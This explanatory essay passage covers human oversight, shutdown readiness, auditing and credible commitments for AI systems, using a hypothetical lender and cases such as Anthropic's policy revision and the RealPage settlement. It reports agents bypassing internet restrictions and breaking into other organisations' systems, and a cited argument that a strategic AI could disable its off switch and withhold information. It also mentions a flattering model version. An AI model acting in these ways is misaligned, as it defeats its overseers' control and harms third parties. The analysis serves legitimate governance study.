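Other studies suggest that people defer too much. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that adding recommendations changed the judges' decisions even where the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame,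 because they can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) suggests that blame also affects when people override. Judges who faced a contested election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct rates barely changed. Someone who makes bad overrides when their career is safe can therefore still defer too much when an override would put it at risk. A lender that punishes loan officers only for overrides that go wrong will probably get fewer overrides, including good ones.

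In a 2024 meta-analysis, which Hill summarises, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did no better on average than whichever of the two was better alone, although results varied by task. A comparison with people alone can miss this. Suppose officers alone would have a default rate of 9 per cent, the system alone 6 per cent, and the two together 7 per cent. The lender could truthfully report that the system had improved its officers' decisions, even though the system would have done better without them.

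All these results depend on how researchers judge the decisions. The system's low $50 instalments postpone 400 defaults until after month 12, so an officer who replaced them with equal instalments would appear to have caused those defaults. If the lender judges its officers by the same 12-month figure as its system, it will train or dismiss the officers who limit the system's unintended influence.

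The lender could learn more by testing overrides directly. Officers would mark approved applicants they wanted to reject, and the lender would make a randomly chosen half of these loans. If 10 per cent of 200 such borrowers defaulted over the life of the loan, compared with 6 per cent of other borrowers, that would be fairly good evidence that the officers had noticed a real risk. The lender should leave out cases where an officer objects that the terms would harm the borrower, because a repayment record can't show whether they did.

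### Laws that require human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, do not yet apply to credit scoring.

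The articles don't set a minimum time for an officer to review each case or require a company to prove that its officers improve decisions. The lender with four reviewers could train them, give each one an override button and claim to comply. A regulator might not agree, since two minutes per case may not be enough for effective oversight.

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them. The rules then make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors escape responsibility by blaming the person who approved the decision. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the use, provide evidence that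 the proposed oversight works, and let the public review its case.

A defender of oversight could reply that the best tenth of the judges did improve on the algorithm, so companies might need to choose and train reviewers better. They could add that removing reviewers would leave nobody to correct a flawed system's obvious mistakes. These replies are reasonable, but they support Green's demand for evidence, because a company can't know whether its reviewers resemble the best tenth of judges or the rest until it has measured their decisions.

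*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate a recommendation. It adds that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. The lender could test its own process by placing 20 contracts with low first-year instalments among the month's applications and, before paying out, cancelling any that officers approve. If officers stop only four, the approval step is mostly a formality.

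### Whether the company can still stop the system

As Wiener saw, an off switch is not enough without timely information. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies Aghion and Tirole's model to this problem. A system that acted strategically could have an incentive to disable the switch, and also to withhold the information a person needs to use it. The same problem can arise even if the lender's system isn't strategic, because someone relying on a monthly report that leaves out rescheduled loans would miss a reason to stop the system.

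Even a well-informed manager may be unable to afford a shutdown if too few staff remain to do the system's work. Suppose the lender has kept only two of its loan officers. Without the system, they can review 96 applications a day and approve about 32 loans instead of 333. If each loan earns $400, stopping the system costs about $120,000 a day, so a manager who suspects a fault that costs $50,000 a day will leave it running. If the lender still had 21 experienced officers, the same manager could use the same switch at once and lose very little.

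Park describes how a company could lose this ability. Decisions that set departments against each other, such as whether to put safety or speed first, are tiresome to negotiate, so managers may hand them to an AI system and treat its answer as a tie-breaker. Over time, the company may forget how to settle such conflicts itself and become more dependent on the vendor. Park has no data on this and offers it as a possibility for future research. It is plausible that this could happen at the lender, where new managers might never have set a lending policy without the system.

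Skills can fade even among people who keep their jobs. Grote and colleagues cite the crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the flight computers switched to a mode that required the pilots to fly manually. The pilots couldn't make sense of the situation and responded wrongly. They had the right and the means to control the plane, but they had to take over from the automation at the most difficult moment.

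The lender could prepare for a shutdown without keeping 21 officers idle. It could write a simple rule, such as refusing applicants whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income, and update it every year. At worst, the rule would be no better than choosing at random, and the default rate would rise from 6 to 8.7 per cent. The roughly nine extra defaults a day would cost at most $45,000, so stopping the system for the $50,000 fault would be worthwhile even with a poor fallback. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within about a day partly because it had a previous version to restore.

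A shutdown also need not be complete. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats authority as a weight between the AI system and a separately tested fallback:

decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × fallback recommendation

Here α is the share of authority that the company gives the AI. If the AI recommends an interest rate of 14 per cent, the fallback recommends 10 per cent, and α is 0.25, the borrower pays 11 per cent. Managers can lower α as soon as they have doubts about the AI and set it to 0 if the doubts prove correct. In Dixon's simulations, a policy that adjusted α as evidence arrived did better than simpler rules in most conditions, but a simpler rule did better when the AI was consistently poor. The formula only works if the company keeps the fallback running. It suits interest rates better than loan approvals, because a lender can't average an approval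 and a refusal.

The lender can best test whether it is ready to shut down the system by practicing. It could switch the system off for one day every three months and record how many applications it processes, how long they take and how many of that day's loans eventually default. Staff could also decide 50 applications a day without seeing the system's recommendation, which would keep one officer's skills in use. If managers keep postponing the drill because it would disrupt business, they would probably also hesitate to switch the system off in an emergency.

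### Who answers for the result

The lender's executives decide how many reviewers it employs, but an officer's name appears on each approval. Grote and colleagues warn against arrangements like this, in which someone with control passes the accountability to someone without it. An officer with two minutes per application can't prevent most bad loans, even when held responsible for them. Grote and colleagues cite evidence that accountability is more stressful for people with little control over their work, and a finding that it reduces bias only if people understand the bias and its effects.

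Their theory assigns accountability according to how far people can understand and predict the system:

- If users can understand and correct it, they can answer for its results.
- If it is too complex for users, its developers should answer, because they can still freeze it or restrict where it operates.
- If executives push developers to build something that even the developers can't control, the executives should answer.

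For the lender, this could mean that officers are responsible for cases they had ten minutes and a full file to review. The team that built the model would be responsible for its tests and limits, and the executives for the number of reviewers, the bonus scheme and the fallback.

Grote and colleagues also propose that these groups negotiate the division and revise it as the system changes, because none of them has full control. But shared responsibility can leave nobody clearly to blame. The researchers recognise that some parties may try to keep control while avoiding accountability, and they expect cooperation to prevent this if everyone understands that pure self-interest leads to worse results. That may be optimistic in a company where executives set everyone else's pay. The researchers have not yet tested their theory's propositions.

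Human oversight also depends on whom the people in charge answer to and when. Suppose one executive controls the loan terms, the reviewers and the off switch, and answers to a board that looks only at defaults in the first 12 months. That executive has both control and accountability, but still has a reason to approve $50 instalments if they delay defaults past month 12. To change that incentive, the board would have to judge the executive on losses at month 36 and delay part of the bonus until then.

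## What makes a company's promise believable to others

A board that delays executives' bonuses until month 36 gives them a reason to avoid low early instalments. However, borrowers and regulators can't see the bonus contracts, and the board can change them after a bad year. The lender would benefit if outsiders believed its promise, because applicants might choose the lender over a rival and a regulator might let it use its system more freely. But once they have relied on the promise, the lender may gain by breaking it, which economists call a commitment problem.

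*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that parties who can't make credible commitments miss gains that both could have had. It also lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks, since a promise that nobody can revise may turn out to be wrong.

### When it pays to keep a limit

A company that cares only about money will keep a limit if

yearly gain from lifting it < chance of detection × penalty + expected loss of future business

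Suppose the lender has promised not to use the harsh late fee, which would prevent 200 defaults a month and cause 100 others. If the lender recovers a third of the $3,750 owed after six payments, each default costs it $2,500. With 100 fewer defaults, the fee would save the lender $250,000 a month, or $3 million a year, not counting income from the fee.

Suppose also that the penalty for breaking the promise is $20 million and the chance of detection is 10 per cent. Leaving lost business aside, the expected penalty is $2 million, so the lender gains by breaking its promise. If audits raise the chance of detection to 40 per cent, the expected penalty is $8 million and the lender does better to keep it. At 15 per cent, the expected penalty equals the gain from breaking the promise.

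The lender doesn't need a full audit every year to reach a 40 per cent average chance of the fee being found. Suppose the chance is 70 per cent in a year with a full audit and 10 per cent in a year without one. If a regulator orders audits in a randomly chosen half of years, the average is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40 per cent. But the lender must not know in advance which years those are, or it will charge the fee in the others.

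A penalty above $30 million would also be enough without audits. But if the lender earns $400 on each of its 120,000 yearly loans, it earns $48 million a year in total, and a court may hesitate to impose a fine that could close the company, which would weaken the threat.

A limit that holds this year may fail later if the gain from breaking it grows. With a 40 per cent chance of detection, the lender will keep its promise only while that gain stays below $8 million. The condition must also hold for the person who makes the decision. An executive who expects to leave before anyone discovers the fee may ignore a penalty that the company will pay.

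### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that tied stricter safeguards to specified levels of model ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment.

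Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement. The first was that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that it was high. The second was that governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The third was that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

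Competition was another reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments with the change. Some concluded that no AI developer's safety commitments deserve trust, and many now expect Anthropic to make some effort but do nothing that would interfere much with its business.

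The condition for keeping a limit helps explain what happened. Detection was certain because Anthropic announced the change itself, but the only penalty was a loss of trust, and the gain from dropping the pledge grew as competitors advanced. Anthropic's record before the revision also fits. In May 2025, it activated the safeguards for the level it had then reached, at what it called reasonable cost. So the policy affected the company's behaviour while compliance was manageable, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge before compliance became very burdensome.

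The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic publishes safety goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports with few or no redactions, and their review is public. Anthropic appoints the experts, and in February it said that its current models did not yet require a review. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, but outsiders who rely on the policy must keep checking which version is in force.

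### Pauses and pledges in 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some work later that year, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes how OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. In September an agent in another training run got around the company's internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

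These pauses delayed the companies in a competitive market, so they are better evidence of restraint than a policy document. But they don't show that either company would stop when stopping was against its interests. After a public break-in, continuing could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, so pausing may have been the less harmful choice for the company. Each company also decided for itself which work to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

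A shared promise could reduce the pressure from competitors that Anthropic had complained about. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). If all six companies keep to it, none loses ground to the others by doing so. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An external auditor could raise the chance of detecting a broken promise, but without a legal penalty the only deterrent is the loss of business or reputation.

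### Audits required by law

Illinois has gone further. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, a law signed on 6 July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in January 2028. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It concerns catastrophic risks, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The lender would be far outside the law's scope, but it could arrange a similar audit of its own system.

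Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the framework and met the law's reporting duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

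OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without established national standards, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. The bill's sponsor in the House replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. TechNet's objection is serious, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether a developer had followed a vaguely worded framework. A developer can reduce this problem by writing rules an auditor can test, such as a limit on what an agent may connect to.

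The penalties are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments, lists a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties. Even the smallest company covered by the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than a day. Even if every violation were detected, a $1 million penalty would deter only those worth less than $1 million to the company, unless a court counted many violations at once or customers left.

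A developer can also change its framework. It must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but the provisions on changes don't require anyone else's approval. A company could therefore weaken a limit and then pass an audit against the weaker version. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge would probably have met the requirement to publish and justify changes, because the company published the change and its reasons. The American plans for updating medical devices are stricter, since a maker generally needs regulatory review to change the plan itself.

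### Independence, secrecy and cost

Under the Illinois law, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor. If an audit costs $500,000 a year and the auditor hopes for ten years of work, an unwelcome report could cost it $5 million in future fees.

An outside audit can make a company's promise more believable, but less so if the company chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers instead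 assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Judging an AI developer's safety controls is harder than measuring smoke, so an auditor who wanted to please the developer might find it even easier to misreport.

Trade secrets limit what an auditor can publish. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to read documents on the developer's premises. Developers can also redact published reports, although they must generally describe and justify each redaction. These rules protect developers from rivals, but readers may be unable to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

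The amount of secret material an auditor needs depends on the limit. To check the lender's rule on first-year instalments, an auditor needs the contracts and payment records, but not the model. A short program could check all 10,000 contracts in a month, so the chance of finding a violation would be close to 100 per cent. To check that nobody had rewarded the system for harsh terms, the auditor would need the training code, the scores and the records of which versions managers had rejected. Another advantage of action limits is therefore that outsiders can check them more cheaply.

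Auditing the lender at random in half of all years would cost it $250,000 a year on average, or about 0.5 per cent of its $48 million in earnings. A small lender with a tenth of the loans might pay almost as much, which would be about 5 per cent of its earnings and could drive it out of the market. Regulators could reserve full audits for large lenders and check only the contracts of small ones.

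### Evaluators inside the company

A yearly audit may come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than seven weeks after first reaching the internet without permission. An evaluator working inside the company might have heard about the earlier warning and asked why testing continued.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. METR's visit to OpenAI had already shown what such access can reveal, even though OpenAI limited METR's access.

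The pledges are voluntary, so the main penalty for breaking them is publicity. An evaluator who finds a problem can report it, or leave and say why, but only if the company hasn't forbidden this in a contract. Evaluators who share an office with developers for years may become reluctant to embarrass them, and the evaluators' employer may fear losing access. A company could make its pledge more credible by giving evaluators a fixed term, letting them choose what to examine, and agreeing in advance that they may announce any refusal of access. It could also pay them through a fund it doesn't control, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

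An embedded evaluator would be most useful to the lender before a release. She could read the test results for all 20 versions of the model, while an auditor who arrived a year later might see only the one managers chose. The evaluator could also ask why that version had so few defaults before month 12.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and can demand access to those models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules.

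Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can request documents and, if these are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require access to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

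The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Even with a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine would be €60 million, many times the maximum penalty for a later violation in Illinois. But a court can reduce a fine, and the Commission hasn't had this power long enough to show how often it will use it.

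These powers wouldn't cover the lender's own credit model, because it does only one job. If the lender used a general-purpose model to negotiate with borrowers, the Commission could examine the model's developer. The lender's use of the model would raise separate questions under the rules for high-risk systems. Even a safe model could charge a borrower a harsh fee if the lender instructed it to.

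### What RealPage's software may learn from

American courts can also impose limits on an individual company. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued it, alleging that landlords who should have been competing used the software to share private data and align their rents. ProPublica, which investigated RealPage in 2022, reports that one landlord said it had raised rents by more than 25 per cent within 11 months of adopting the software. RealPage's lawyer said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

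The two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a judge had approved it by 19 May 2026, according to Grace Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing and, as Newsday reported of the proposal, would pay no damages. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the proposed terms, which treat training a model separately from using it:

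- When the software recommends a rent, it may use public data and the landlord's own private data. It may not use competing landlords' private data, apart from some old survey results. A building with too little history may also borrow records from another metropolitan area.
- When RealPage trains its models, it may use private data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease that is still in force.
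- The existing models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state. RealPage may not use private data to train new models that distinguish between areas within the country at all.
- Landlords must set their own conditions for accepting recommendations automatically. If the software lets rents rise above its price ceiling by some percentage, it must let them fall below its price floor by the same percentage.

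The old software could recommend rents above its ceiling but not below its floor, so the rule on floors and ceilings removes a bias towards higher rents. The restrictions on data should make it harder for the software to react to a nearby competitor's current rents.

The terms also make violations easier to detect. The Justice Department chooses a monitor, paid by RealPage, who interviews employees, collects documents and reports every year. The department can inspect the software's code and ask for documents that explain how RealPage trains it. RealPage's general counsel must certify compliance every year. If RealPage breaks the terms, a court can hold it in contempt, and the government has to prove only that the violation more likely than not occurred.

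The monitor serves for three years, with a possible 18-month extension, while the judgment lasts seven years unless the government ends it early. Violations may therefore be less likely to be caught in the final years, although the department keeps its right to inspect the code.

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger competition enforcement, argued that the settlement restricts data but may not restrict the software's effect on rents. Suppose RealPage used no private data and recommended a 20 per cent increase to every landlord in a city. Each landlord might feel safe raising rents by 10 per cent, knowing that competitors had probably received the same advice. A $1,500 rent would rise to $1,650, but because no landlord had accepted the recommended $1,800, an inspector who counted accepted recommendations would conclude that the software had no influence.

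This agrees with the experiments in which pricing agents kept prices high without sharing private information. Blocking one route to higher rents leaves others open, and the institute identified several. RealPage can train its models on recent local data from public sources, such as the property website Zillow. Landlords can also type in what they know about their competitors. According to the Justice Department's statement, RealPage may not pass such data on to others, but the institute reads the terms as letting the software use the data in its recommendations.

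The institute also found an ambiguity that could undo the main restriction. The judgment bars the software from using data from "unaffiliated" properties, which could mean every building with a different owner from the one whose rent the software is setting, or only buildings whose owners don't use the software. The second reading would let RealPage continue to combine data from all its customers. The institute thought other parts of the text supported the stricter reading, but it wanted the department to settle the point because RealPage would have an incentive to adopt the looser one.

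Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the Justice Department told the court the settlement fully resolved its concerns. The proposed terms let the department seek further measures within five years if it decides that the judgment has not fixed the problem. It could use that power if rents remained too high, but it would need evidence that the software was the cause. The institute asked the department to monitor rents in the affected cities. Rents also depend on jobs and new construction, so a rise alone would be weak evidence of that. Comparing similar cities that differ in how many landlords use the software would give better evidence, though still weaker than a randomised experiment.

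It is also unclear how much the settlement changed. According to Bisnow, RealPage had said that it already trained its models on older data and that the vast majority of the data behind its daily recommendations already complied. If so, RealPage gives up little by keeping the limit, which makes the promise more believable but less useful to renters. The institute also cites research that links pricing software to faster rent cuts when demand is weak, and the restrictions could slow those cuts by making the software rely on older, less local data.

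Private lawsuits produced the larger payments. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Renters had sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. A company weighing the gain from aligned rents against possible penalties therefore has to include renters' claims as well as whatever a regulator might demand.

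### Liability for products that keep learning

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured people to bring claims over software, which it treats as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

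Suppose an insulin pump adjusts its doses by learning from a patient's readings, and after six months learns to give too much. Under the old rules, the manufacturer could argue that the pump had no defect when it left the factory. The new directive generally removes that defence if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. A court judging whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale.

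Under this directive, the check on the pump comes after an injury, through the courts, rather than from an inspector in advance. If the patient has a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The court must protect trade secrets, but the manufacturer can't refuse to disclose evidence because it contains them.

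Manufacturers found liable must pay compensation, which increases with the harm. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep records, test updates and limit how far a product can change by itself. The incentive is weaker for defects that could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, because manufacturers can usually escape liability for them. Courts will have to decide how this defence applies to a system whose makers knew that it might learn something unexpected.

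The directive would do little for the lender's borrowers. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or private data, but not purely financial losses such as a late fee or a higher interest rate. And a lender that uses its own model in-house may not have put a product on the market at all.

### Proving which model ran

Any of these checks can fail if the company shows inspectors one model and uses another on customers. Cryptography can make this much harder.

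A program can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from any file. Changing a single number in the model gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. The lender could give a regulator the hash of the version that passed its update gate. For each decision, the system would record the applicant's details, the terms, the time and the hash of the model, along with the hash of the previous record. The lender would sign each record with a secret digital key and send the hash of the latest record to the regulator every day. If someone changed or removed a record after that, the hashes would no longer match those the regulator held.

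A signature proves who signed a record, but not that the record is true. The lender could run a harsher model and record the hash of the approved one. An auditor can test for this by rerunning the approved model on a random sample of recorded applications. If the lender had changed the terms in 1 per cent of cases, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This test works only if the model gives the same answer each time, so the lender also has to record any random numbers the model used.

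If rerunning the model would reveal too much, the lender could use a secure processor, which signs a statement about the program it has loaded. The auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need for that trust by showing mathematically that a model with a given hash produced a given answer, without revealing the model. Such proofs take far more computing than the decision itself, so they suit a small credit model better than a large language model.

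The lender could also leave decisions out of the log. For approved loans, an auditor can compare the number of records with the number of payments from the lender's bank account. Rejected applications produce no payment, so the lender should give every applicant a signed receipt that they can check against the log.

Even a complete and accurate log can't show what the model caused. Suppose it proves that the approved model set the terms for all 10,000 borrowers in a month, and that 500 of them defaulted. If 600 would have defaulted on the standard contract, the model reduced defaults by 100. If 400 would have, it increased them by 100. The log would be identical in both cases, because it records only what happened under the terms that borrowers received. Likewise, a log of RealPage's training data could prove that every record was more than a year old, but not how the software affected rents.

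To estimate the system's effect, outsiders need a holdout group and assurance that the lender didn't fill it with risky borrowers to make the system look good. Before applications arrive, the lender and the auditor can each choose a long secret number and exchange hashes of those numbers. After applications close, they reveal the numbers and combine them to pick the holdout group. A changed number wouldn't match its hash, so neither can control who is picked. The auditor could then trust the comparison of default rates. But to learn whether the system's borrowers had paid the lender by falling behind on their rent, the auditor would still have to ask them or their landlords.
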